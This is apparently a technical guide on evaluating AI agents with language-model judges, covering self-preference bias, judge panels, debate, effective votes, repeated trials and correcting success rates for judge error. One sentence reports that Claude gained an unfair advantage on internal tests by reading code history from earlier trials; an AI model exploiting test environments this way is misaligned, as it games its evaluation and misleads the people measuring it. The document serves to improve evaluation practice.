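If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, that model's bias towards its own output is 2. Both rankings are of the same answer, so its quality cancels out.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94, and Qwen3.8-27B the smallest, at 0.32. A judge that moves its own answer up also pushes the others down, which slightly inflates these figures. If all eight were equally biased, this effect would account for about an eighth of the 1.22.

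The ranking also limits how much bias a judge can show, which affects the comparison between judges. Claude Opus 5 showed a bias of only 0.97, but it could hardly have shown more, because it ranked its own answer first almost every time and the other judges already ranked that answer second on average.

Without a rubric, the bias was 1.26 places on 100 of the questions, so the five criteria hadn't caused it. On another 200 questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, when the researchers labelled every answer with the name of its model. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and the length of the conversation had no clear effect on it.

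Judges' scores and ranks sometimes suggested opposite biases towards their own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. It probably gave low scores in general. An evaluator who looked only at its scores would conclude that it was biased against its own answers.

Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows that judges disagree with other judges about their own work, but does not show that they are wrong. The programming results are stronger evidence that judges make errors. Neither study tested judges on long research reports with citations.

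### Possible causes

Judges may favor their own output because they prefer familiar wording. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and it is usually low for the model's own output. If familiarity were the whole cause, self-preference should disappear among equally familiar texts. Pombal and colleagues tested this with nine open-weight judges. In the quarter of texts with the lowest perplexity, the self-preference ratio was still 1.48 for code, but only 1.03 for medical answers and 0.94 for IFEval. Familiarity may therefore explain much of the effect on prose but not on code. GPT-5 wasn't among the nine because the test requires access to a model's internal probabilities.

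A judge might also recognise its own text. The researchers asked the same nine judges whether they had written each piece of work. On code, the ratio was 1.88 when the judge correctly claimed its own work and 0.72 when it didn't. On medical answers, the ratios were 1.01 and 0.78. This is a correlation, and a judge may be more likely to claim work that looks right to it. The small effect of names in the study by Ansari and colleagues also suggests that knowing who wrote an answer matters little. A shared style or a shared idea of what makes a good answer could lead a judge both to recognise its own work and to prefer it.

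Shared errors are a third possibility, and probably an important one for code. A model that misreads a problem when it writes a program may misread it the same way when it grades the program. In the drug-company example, an agent might wrongly include the research costs of acquired firms, and a judge built on the same model might make the same mistake and pass the report. This would have the same effect on the score as favouritism, though it would be closer to a blind spot.

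Judges from different model families share some errors too. On tests that all 12 models had failed, five such judges agreed more often than chance would predict, so they tended to pass the same wrong programs.

### Reducing self-preference

The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a different family than the agent. Avoiding the exact model isn't enough, because GPT-OSS-120B was more lenient towards GPT-5's failed programs than towards its own (a ratio of 9.0 versus 6.0). The precaution isn't possible when a benchmark compares agents from every major family, because every leading judge is then related to at least one of them. Family preference could explain why DRACO's Claude judge favoured Claude Opus 4.5 over OpenAI's o3 agent when its Gemini judge didn't. But the Claude judges in the rubric study showed little family preference on medical answers, so other differences between the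 judges may be responsible.

Hiding model names is worth doing for other reasons but removes almost none of the bias. More reasoning doesn't help much. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low effort and 1.60 at high effort, a difference well within the margin of error. Where code can check a criterion, as with the programming tests, using it instead of a judge avoids the problem. For the remaining criteria, the evaluator can have people label some failed reports from each agent, then compare the judge's false-pass rates across agents. Discarding criteria on which judges often disagree also reduced self-preference on IFEval, but in a research rubric that could remove difficult and important requirements.

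A panel helps because a judge that favours its own model has only one vote. On the programming tests, a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's work from 20.2 to 4.2, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, the reductions were too small to be statistically clear.

Self-preference may account for only part of the remaining 4.2. The same panel had a ratio of only 0.4 for Gemma 3 27B, a model much weaker at programming, which suggests that the panel's verdicts also reflect how easy each model's mistakes are to spot. GPT-5 still had a vote on its own programs. An evaluator could exclude the votes of any judge related to the agent, but that wouldn't remove errors that the other judges share with it.

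## One judge or several

"Several judges" can mean any of four arrangements, which correct different kinds of error. The table compares them with the simplest setup, in which one judge applies a 20-criterion rubric to a report in a single call.

| Arrangement | How it works | Calls per report |
|---|---|---|
| One call per criterion | One judge reads the report again for each criterion. | 20 |
| Repeated voting | One judge grades the report five times, and the majority verdict on each criterion counts. | 5 |
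| Panel | Three different models grade the report separately, and a program combines their verdicts. | 3 |
| Debate | Three judges grade the report, read one another's verdicts and revise their own for up to five rounds. | Up to 18 |

An evaluator can also combine them. Three models that each make one call per criterion need 60 calls.

### One call per criterion or one for the whole rubric

Research on human graders supports one argument for judging each criterion in a separate call. A grader who likes one aspect of a piece of work tends to mark up the others too, which psychologists call the halo effect, and a judge that applies several criteria together may do the same. Separate calls also let the judge search a long text for one thing at a time.

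Anthropic settled on a single call to grade its research agent. Its engineers tried using multiple judges for the components of a report, but found that one call with one prompt gave the most consistent scores and the closest match to human judgment. They published no figures, and it is unclear whether the version they rejected had one judge or several for each of the five criteria.

Peng and colleagues measured the effect on six models, using a fifth of RuVerBench. On research reports, putting several criteria into one call raised or lowered accuracy only slightly. On coding trajectories, all six models lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more, probably because the judge has to find several sets of evidence in one reading of a long trajectory. The sizes of these losses are rough estimates because the sample has so few unmet coding criteria.

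The two findings are compatible, since Anthropic was grading research reports, where a single call loses little accuracy. But the RuVerBench results don't explain why Anthropic found the single call better rather than about equal. The reason may be that Anthropic's criteria overlap. If a report gives a correct budget but cites the wrong page for it, a judge that sees the whole rubric can deduct for citation accuracy alone, while separate judges might deduct for both citation accuracy and factual accuracy. Nobody has tested this explanation. Anthropic's rubric also includes tool efficiency, which depends on the agent's trajectory, so an evaluator who copies the rubric might want to grade that criterion in a separate call.

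*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) makes the same comparison on texts much shorter than most research reports. Three low-priced judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, graded nine sets of human-labelled texts, including chemistry answers, health advice and essays by language learners. Each judge graded every set both ways, which gave 27 comparisons. The single call was more accurate in 13, less accurate in 11 and exactly as accurate in three. Only four differences were statistically clear, two in each direction. With the single call, Luna and Gemini each gained about six points on the learners' essays, which they had been marking too harshly and now marked slightly less harshly.

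Many verdicts can change even when accuracy stays similar. Luna gave a different verdict on 24% of the criteria when it graded them in a single call instead of separate calls. Repeating an identical single-call request changed 14% of its verdicts. An evaluator who changes the method halfway through a project may see individual criteria change from pass to fail even if the average stays the same.

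Grading each criterion in a separate call required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much with Luna and Gemini, mainly because a judge writes some reasoning for every criterion either way. The cost ratio should be higher for long work. Grading a 7,100-token report on 26 criteria separately means reading about 185,000 tokens instead of 7,100, and a coding trajectory of average length would take almost 1.3 million. Many providers charge less for the opening of a prompt that they have recently processed. An evaluator can get this discount by putting the report before the criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch's prompts put the criterion first, so Luna's provider charged full price for almost every text on each call.

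### What repeated voting can correct

Repeated voting addresses the random part of a judge's errors, which can be large. When Rao and Callison-Burch repeated identical requests, Gemini changed 7% of its verdicts and DeepSeek changed 12%, although both ran at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible.

Suppose a judge grades 100 criteria. It is always right on 70 of them, right 80% of the time on another 20, and right only 10% of the time on the last 10. If the votes on each criterion are independent, these are the average numbers of correct verdicts:

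| Criteria | One vote | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 on which the judge is always right | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 20 on which it is usually right | 16.0 | 17.9 | 18.8 |
| 10 on which it is usually wrong | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Total | 87.0 | 88.2 | 88.9 |

Voting moves the result on each criterion towards the judge's most common verdict. This helps on criteria the judge usually gets right, but it removes the occasional correct verdicts on criteria the judge usually gets wrong. The total cannot rise above 90, however many votes are taken.

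One of the last 10 criteria might be that every budget is for the 2025 financial year. If a judge relies on the report's opening statement and misses a 2024 figure, it will make the same mistake almost every time it grades the report, so five passing verdicts from it are hardly better evidence than one.

In the RuVerBench experiment, repeated voting improved accuracy modestly on research reports and more on coding trajectories, where single verdicts were less stable. Most of the improvement came within three to five votes. Peng and colleagues recommend starting in that range and checking whether more votes help enough to justify running them.

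### The case for a panel

A panel can correct a judge's consistent error if most of the other members don't share it. The mathematical argument for panels is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every judge is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the accuracy of a majority vote rises toward 100% as the panel grows. If each judge is right 80% of the time, for example, a panel of three is right 89.6% of the time and a panel of nine is right 98.0% of the time.

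Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) argued for panels of language models in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They compared GPT-4, then the usual judge, with a panel of three small models: Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-3.5 and Command R, which was made by the researchers' employer, Cohere. In most of the tests, the judge had to decide whether an answer to a factual question matched a reference answer.

On questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the panel's kappa with human labels was 0.763, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4. When the judges ranked chatbots, the panel's rankings had a correlation of 0.917 with those on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4's rankings. At the prices of the time, the three small models together cost about one-seventh to one-eighth as much as GPT-4 Turbo.

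The prompt accounts for much of GPT-4's poor result on Natural Questions. Verga and colleagues suspected that the model was drawing on its own knowledge instead of comparing the answer with the reference. When they told it not to "overthink", its kappa rose to 0.725, which closed most of the gap with the panel.

### How many votes a panel is worth

The jury theorem depends on independent errors. To see what happens without them, write 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, and assume that all k judges have the same error rate. The verdict of a single judge then has some variance v. If r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the variance of the panel's average error is

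v × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

With n independent judges, the variance would be v / n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would have the same variance:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

A panel of k judges is equivalent to k independent votes if the judges' errors are unrelated (r = 0), but to only one vote if they always make the same errors (r = 1).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. There were 1,000 such pairs from a dataset called MNLI, and the majority of 100 human labels counted as the correct answer for each. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth

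9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 votes.

More judges of the same kind would add little. Five judges with this correlation are equivalent to 1.95 independent votes, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Effective votes measure how much averaging reduces random variation, not how accurate the panel is. Two independent but poor judges count as two effective votes and may still be wrong most of the time. Kohli therefore also compared the panel's actual accuracy with an estimate of what independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have achieved.

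| Task | Effective votes | Expected if independent | Panel | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 94.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI (similar sentence pairs) | 2.35 | 91.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the likelier explanation) | 2.48 | 96.3% | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better answer) | 1.99 | 99.5% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, the panel was only 0.2 points ahead of the best judge, well within the margin of error. On the other three tasks, it was 2.5 to 6.5 points behind.

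Some of the correlation comes from the questions. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and any judge is likely to miss the majority label on those. Ten human labels were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 votes by the same formula. But ambiguity can't explain all of the correlation, because the models' errors were also strongly correlated on RewardBench, where the correct answers are fixed.

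Changing the prompt or the order of the labels hardly affected the result. Asking the judges to reason step by step made it slightly worse, raising the correlation to 0.456 and lowering the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Giving more weight to the votes of more accurate judges raised accuracy on MNLI by only 0.2 points, even though the weights came from items with known answers.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeated the measurement on the same three sentence tasks with 32 models, most of them newer. The panel was worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes, no more than Kohli's nine judges. The formula gives an average error correlation of 0.43 to 0.49, higher than the 0.33 to 0.39 in Kohli's panel. The newer models therefore seem to share more of their errors, although the larger panel also has more models from the same families.

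How many votes a panel is worth depends partly on what the evaluator wants from it. Li and colleagues measured how closely the panel's mix of verdicts matched the mix of human labels, instead of counting right and wrong answers. By that measure, the same 32 judges were worth 2.3 to 3.8 human labels. The measure is more relevant to matters of taste than to whether a report names the right three companies.

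### Better than the average judge or the best one

A panel can be better than its average member and worse than its best one, so the evidence for and against panels looks less contradictory when these two comparisons are separated.

Verga and colleagues mainly compared their panel with GPT-4, a judge they chose from outside the panel, and not with the average individual judge, as Kohli writes. They also published every member's score, so readers can compare the panel with its best member. The panel was ahead on two sets of factual questions and on the chatbot rankings, and slightly behind Claude 3 Haiku on a third set, HotpotQA. Kohli's own comparison is with the best single judge, which an evaluator can identify only with labelled examples.

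*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) also compared panels with the best single judge. It tested 16 small models, with up to 14 billion parameters, as judges. Each judge saw the reference answer and decided whether a student model's answer to a mathematics, science or general-knowledge question was correct. The most accurate judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. Of the ten possible panels of three drawn from the top five judges, the best was right 89.61% of the time. The gain of 0.06 points is smaller than the margin of error, and it is slightly exaggerated because the best panel was chosen after the results were known.

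Rao and Callison-Burch combined their three language-model judges by taking the middle score, or the majority verdict on yes-or-no criteria. They compared the result with the most accurate judge on each set of texts, chosen with hindsight. The panel tied with that judge on one set of dialogues and trailed it on the other eight sets, by up to 12.8 points.

The next table compares some of these panels with the average score of their members and the score of their best member. The averages are calculated from the members' published scores. The figures from Verga and colleagues are kappas, and the others are accuracies.

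| Study and task | Average member | Best member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verga and colleagues, Natural Questions | 0.736 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| Verga and colleagues, HotpotQA | 0.840 | 0.873 | 0.867 |
| Kohli, MNLI | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Laddha and colleagues, best of ten panels | 89.27% | 89.55% | 89.61% |
| Rao and Callison-Burch, health advice | 75.4% | 79.6% | 77.4% |
| Rao and Callison-Burch, learners' essays | 19.6% | 29.9% | 17.1% |

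The panel beats its average member in every row except the last, and on seven of the nine sets in Rao and Callison-Burch's full data. A panel can fail when two weaker judges make the same mistake and outvote a better one, as happened on the essays. Gemini matched the human score on 30% of the criteria, while the other two judges matched it on only 14% and 15%. Those two usually scored too low, so the middle score was often too low as well.

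Using a different kind of judge didn't eliminate shared errors. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, one of the typed decision models that return probabilities instead of text. They checked how the three language-model judges had graded the criteria behind 84 of Jev's most confident errors. Those judges gave the same wrong answer in 96% of cases, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Some of these cases may reflect doubtful labels, because the human raters had often disagreed about them.

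Voting cannot produce the correct answer if no judge gave it. Jev and the three language models were all wrong on 64% of the criteria for the essays, and on 17% to 32% for the other six sets with graded scales.

The researchers also simulated a cheaper combination, in which Jev grades everything and passes only its uncertain verdicts to a language-model judge. On most sets this matched the best language-model judge for less than half the cost. But when the second judge was one of the low-priced models, the combination never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points of accuracy, even with the uncertainty cutoff chosen on the test data.

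### When judges debate

In a debate, judges exchange arguments before giving their final verdicts. This could help if one judge finds something the others missed. For example, a judge that finds the 2024 budget in the drug-company report could point it out to two judges that relied on the opening statement.

Laddha and colleagues tested a version in which three judges gave independent verdicts, then criticised one another's reasoning and revised their own for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed at the end, the majority verdict counted. Some debates used three different models, and others used three copies of the same model.

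No debate was as accurate as its strongest member working alone. Three copies of Qwen3-4B reached 87.04%, while one copy reached 87.81%. Phi-4-mini fell from 87.61% to 86.92%. The best debate between different models reached 84.52%, 3.29 points below its strongest member.

The researchers suggest that a yes-or-no verdict gives the judges little to discuss, so a confident wrong judge can persuade one that was right. Debate also removes the main advantage of a panel, which is independent votes, because the judges read one another's arguments before voting. Their errors may then become more alike.

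This result comes from small models, one debate procedure and questions with reference answers. In earlier work cited by the paper, debate improved the grading of open-ended answers. Judges might also have more to discuss in a long trajectory, where one could point the others to a particular error message. The paper doesn't test that, but its results are a good reason to compare any debate with a simple vote by the same judges before paying for the extra rounds.

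### Whether these results apply to agents

None of these panel and debate studies tested judges on long research reports or agents' trajectories. Most used short texts with a few possible labels, where the main difficulty is interpretation. On a long trajectory, a judge can also overlook a line, and different judges may overlook different lines. Panels could therefore help more with agents' output than with short texts.

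RuVerBench gives some support for this. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 are all accurate judges, but on average their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding trajectories. Peng and colleagues conclude that mistakes depend more on the judge than on the difficulty of the criterion.

An overlap of 16% is still more than chance would produce. The three judges' scores on research reports correspond to roughly 75 errors each per 1,000 criteria. If overlap means shared errors as a percentage of all the criteria that either judge got wrong, two such judges share about 21 errors, compared with about 6 if their errors were independent. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.22, which would give the three judges about 2.1 effective votes. At the correlation of 0.391 in Kohli's main test, three judges would have 1.7.

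The same figures put limits on how many errors a panel of these three judges would make. A majority vote is wrong when at least two of the judges are wrong. If each pair shares 21 errors, that happens on 21 to 63 criteria per 1,000, depending on how many errors all three share. The panel would therefore make fewer errors than its average member, which makes 75, but it might make more or fewer than Gemini, the best of the three on reports, which makes about 53. Peng and colleagues' voting experiment doesn't show whether the panel would beat Gemini, because it used one model at a time.

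A majority vote may also give too many false passes, because two of these three judges tend to be lenient on each kind of work and can outvote the strict one. The strict judge is Claude on reports and GPT-5.4 on coding.

An evaluator mainly concerned about false passes can require all three judges to agree before a criterion passes. Suppose each judge has a false-pass rate and a false-fail rate of 10%, and their errors are independent. A majority vote reduces both rates to 2.8%. Requiring unanimity reduces false passes to 0.1% but raises false fails to 27.1%. Both changes would be smaller if the judges' errors were correlated. Unanimity suits a few mandatory criteria, such as a ban on dangerous medical advice, better than a whole rubric.

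### Choosing when the best judge is unknown

If human labels show that one judge is clearly the most accurate on the evaluator's own kind of work, using that judge alone is usually better than using a panel. It costs less, and in most of these studies it was at least as accurate.

A small set of labels often isn't enough to identify the best judge. With 200 labelled verdicts and an accuracy of about 90%, the margin of error is around plus or minus four percentage points. Comparing the judges on the same verdicts narrows this somewhat, but a lead of two or three points could still be due to chance.

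Results from one task aren't a safe guide to choosing a judge for another. In Kohli's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI, with 84.2%. On MNLI, a very similar task, it scored 68.3%, which was 3.7 points below the panel, and the best judge was Qwen3-32B. On RuVerBench, too, the best judge for research reports was not the best for coding.

In such cases, a panel helps protect an evaluator without labels from relying on a poor judge. Laddha and colleagues formed ten three-judge panels from five judges. The judges ranged from 88.2% to 89.6% in accuracy, and the panels from 88.8% to 89.6%. The worst panel was therefore more accurate than the worst judge, but the best panel hardly improved on the best judge. If the judges have similar prices, a panel costs about three times as much as a single judge.

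Three judges are a sensible start, since the first three of Kohli's nine judges provided 1.7 effective votes on average and the other six added only 0.5. The judges should be similarly accurate, because weaker judges can outvote a better one. For six of the nine judges in Kohli's main test, removing that judge alone made the panel more accurate.

Using judges from different companies limits self-preference but doesn't guarantee that they make different errors. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.39 between models from different families and 0.44 between models from the same one. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Gemini and Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of only 0.16. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel's effective votes from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges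 tended to fail on the same difficult items.

With some labelled work, an evaluator can choose panel members by the errors they make. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and tried replacing one or two of them. Among the panels that were more accurate than the original, they looked for the one with the most varied errors. Across four tasks and both panel sizes, the swaps raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. They also raised the panel's effective size, a measure of how varied the judges' errors are, by 25% to 56%. The judges removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and their replacements ranked between 15th and last.

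Those gains in accuracy may not hold on new work. The researchers chose each panel from thousands of candidates and scored it on the same 1,000 items, so some panels would look slightly better by chance. The gain in variety is larger and more convincing. An evaluator who tries this should choose the panel on one half of the labelled work and test it on the other. With only a few dozen labelled errors, it is safer to drop one of two judges that nearly always fail together than to search for the best combination.

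Disagreement among a panel's judges also shows which verdicts are least reliable. On MNLI, Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the items on which all nine judges agreed and on 63.1% of the rest. An evaluator with limited time for human review can send the disputed criteria to people first. The reviewers also need a random sample of the unanimous verdicts to catch errors that all the judges share.

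## Turning verdicts into a success rate

If a judge passes 65 of an agent's 100 reports, the reported success rate is 65%. But an evaluator usually wants to know how often the agent will succeed on its users' questions, and the reported rate can differ from that for three reasons.

| Source of uncertainty | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | The test questions happen to be easier than real ones. | More tasks, drawn from real use |
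| Variation between trials | The agent finds an annual report in one trial and misses it in the next. | More trials of each task |
| Judge error | The judge passes a report with the wrong year's budget. | Human labels, to measure the error and correct for it |

More tasks also average out the judge's random errors and the variation between trials. They don't remove a consistent error, because a judge that misses the wrong year in 50 reports will still miss it in 5,000.

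### More tasks or more trials

Take an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 30% of the time on the other half, or 60% overall. With N tasks and k trials of each, the variance of its measured success rate is

variance = (B + W / k) / N,

where B is the variance in success rates from task to task (here 0.09) and W is the average variance between trials of the same task (here 0.15).

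| Tasks | Trials of each | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | ±13.6 points |
| 50 | 3 | ±10.4 points |
| 50 | Unlimited | ±8.3 points |
| 150 | 1 | ±7.8 points |

Running 150 tasks once each therefore gives a more precise estimate of the success rate than running 50 tasks three times each. But new tasks can take a lot of work to create (ResearchRubrics needed about 28 hours per question), and only repeated trials of the same task show how consistent an agent is.

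When trials are repeated, 150 runs spread across 50 tasks don't give 150 independent results, because runs of the same task tend to have similar outcomes. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole tasks, each with all its trajectories, and checking how much the results change.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between trials on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that a program grades by running tests. They ran 12 combinations of model, agent software and settings ten times each. Each combination's highest and lowest scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and setting the temperature to 0 didn't make the results repeatable. In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B produced identical reasoning for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let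 me check" in the other. The first run looked in one file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that much variation, detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. Those runs show only that one agent is better than the other on these 500 tasks.

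Judges add random variation of their own. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which uses three judges, the variance from collecting new answers was 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance from regrading old ones. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of tool-using agents, the two were closer. The success rate had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points across new runs and 0.8 to 1.0 points across regradings of the same trajectories. The small variation across regradings shows that the judges were repeatable, but not that they were accurate.

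Trials also need to be independent. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the code history from earlier trials, so each trial should start from a clean environment.

### What 20 tasks can and can't show

On 20 tasks, a rise in success rate from 30% to 80% means 16 successes instead of 6. The margin of error on the difference is about ±27 points, so the 50-point gain is easy to detect. A rise from 80% to 85% is one extra success, with a margin of about ±23 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, an evaluator would need about 900 tasks for each version of the agent.

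Testing both versions on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed. If the two versions get different results on 15% of tasks, about 460 shared tasks are enough to detect the same gain. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, compares systems question by question, as Miller recommended in 2024.

Anthropic's guide suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. A more mature agent needs a larger and harder set, because changes to the agent tend to have smaller effects.

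The share of tasks needed to tell which of two agents is better varies by benchmark. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed published results to find how many tasks were needed to reach the same conclusion as the full benchmark. Huang allowed at most 5% wrong conclusions in each direction and let up to 25% of comparisons end without a conclusion. By that standard, 15% of the tasks were enough for AppWorld and 25% for τ-bench, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. It is often right to leave a close comparison undecided, because an evaluator who insists on naming a winner from a partial run will sometimes pick the wrong one.

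### One success in k trials, or success in all of them

Repeated trials support two further measures. If an agent has the same chance p of success in every trial of a task, and the trials are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k trials = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance of success in all k trials = pᵏ.

If an agent succeeds on each independent attempt with probability p = 0.8, the probability that at least one of k = 3 attempts succeeds (pass@k) is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, and the probability that all three succeed (pass^k) is 0.8³ = 0.512.

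The first measure suits tasks where a successful attempt can be identified, such as fixing a bug when a test suite can check each fix. The second suits a customer-service agent, because every customer expects a correct refund. The first is usually too generous for a research agent, since a reader who doesn't already know the three companies can't tell which of three reports got them right.

The formulas apply to a single task, and putting a benchmark's average into them can give very wrong results. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent built on Devstral-2 succeeded in 63.5% of trials. With that average as p, the formulas give at least one success in five trials on 99% of tasks and success in all five on 10%. The measured figures were 76.2% and 49.1%, because the agent solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

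It is better to calculate each measure task by task and then average. If an agent succeeds in c of m trials of a task, the estimates are

at least one success = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

all successes = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 8 successes in 10 trials and k = 3, the second estimate is 56/120, or 0.47. The first is 1, because any three of the ten trials include a success.

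Judge errors can build up in both measures. If an agent always fails a task and the judge has an independent 10% chance of passing each failure, the judge will pass at least one of five trials 41% of the time. If the agent always succeeds and the judge wrongly fails 5% of successes, the judge will pass all five trials only 77% of the time. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of reliability on long tasks, therefore uses code checks wherever possible and labels the few tasks that need a judge.

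### Correcting for the judge's errors

The correction starts from the earlier formula for a judge's reported rate, where x is the true success rate:

reported rate = (1 − false-fail rate) × x + false-pass rate × (1 − x).

Collecting the terms that contain x gives

reported rate = false-pass rate + (1 − false-fail rate − false-pass rate) × x,

and solving for x gives

true rate = (reported rate − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-fail rate − false-pass rate).

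Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation systems either treat the judge's verdicts as true or rely on informal fixes such as combining several prompts.

The uncorrected rate can be too high or too low. With a false-pass rate of 30% and a false-fail rate of 10%, a judge passes 54% of the runs from an agent that succeeds 40% of the time, and 84% of the runs from one that succeeds 90% of the time. The two errors cancel when the true success rate is 75%.

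A judge can also put two agents in the wrong order if it makes more mistakes on one of them:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 55% |
| False-fail rate | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| False-pass rate | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Successes that pass | 0.95 × 60% = 57% | 0.95 × 55% = 52.25% |
| Failures that pass | 0.20 × 40% = 8% | 0.35 × 45% = 15.75% |
| Reported success rate | 65% | 68% |
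| Corrected success rate | (0.65 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 60% | (0.68 − 0.35) / 0.60 = 55% |

Agent B might have a higher false-pass rate because its failed reports are more fluent, or because it runs on the same model as the judge. The correction ranks the agents correctly only because it uses each agent's own error rates. If it used agent A's rates for both, agent B's corrected score would be (0.68 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 64%, and its false lead would grow from 3 points to 4.

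Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. A Mistral Large judge scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen, and correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the margin of error was so wide that either model could have been far ahead. The correction divides by one minus the sum of the two error rates, which for Gemma was only about 0.09, so small that it magnified every error in the estimate.

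### A fixed judge and a changing agent

Developers often use the same judge to compare each new version of an agent with the last. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) tested whether this is safe, using 35 coding agents with the same basic software but different models or settings. Three judges read each proposed fix for 250 software issues without running it, and the benchmark's tests supplied the true results.

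The median false-pass rate was 66% for both Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and 40% for GPT-6 Sol, whose rate ranged from 2% to 69% depending on the agent. The judges were more likely to pass failures by stronger agents, even when Li compared failures on the same issue. In one comparison, a change of settings lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's test results by 0.4 points, but GPT-6 Sol's verdicts showed a clear gain of 9.6 points.

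Across 20 pairs of versions, the judges' estimate of the difference was off by an average of 3.8 points. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points, because the correction divides by one minus the judge's two error rates. For GPT-5 mini, the median rates are 0.66 and 0.13, so the correction divides by 0.21 and makes any difference in how the judge treats the two versions almost five times as large.

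The judges had the unusually hard task of predicting whether code would work without running it. A judge that checks whether a report names three companies should have much lower error rates, and so a smaller multiplier. But nothing in the study suggests that its error rates would stay the same from one version of an agent to the next.

### Validating a judge on human labels

To estimate a judge's error rates, an evaluator needs labelled runs from the agent under test. A random sample of the agent's current runs is safest, but it will contain few failures if the agent is good. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, 100 labelled runs will contain about 10 failures. If the judge passes 2 of those 10, its false-pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 51%.

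Labelling more of the runs that the judge marked as failures will find more real failures, but the judge will have caught all of these extra ones, so it will look better at catching failures than it is. To correct for this, the evaluator has to weight the results by how common each verdict is among all the runs. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about 10 labelled successes and 10 labelled failures, then using the remaining labels on whichever group adds more uncertainty to the corrected rate.

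Two people should label each run without seeing each other's verdicts or the judge's, because those verdicts could sway them, as the model's labels swayed people in the TREC study. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict, so frequent disagreement may mean that the task or the rubric needs rewriting.

Double labelling halves the number of runs that people can cover. Theoretical work cited in Li and colleagues' study of the 32-judge panel suggests that labelling more items can be better than relabelling the same ones when the budget is large. One compromise is to double-label the first 50 runs or so, fix the unclear criteria and use single labels after that.

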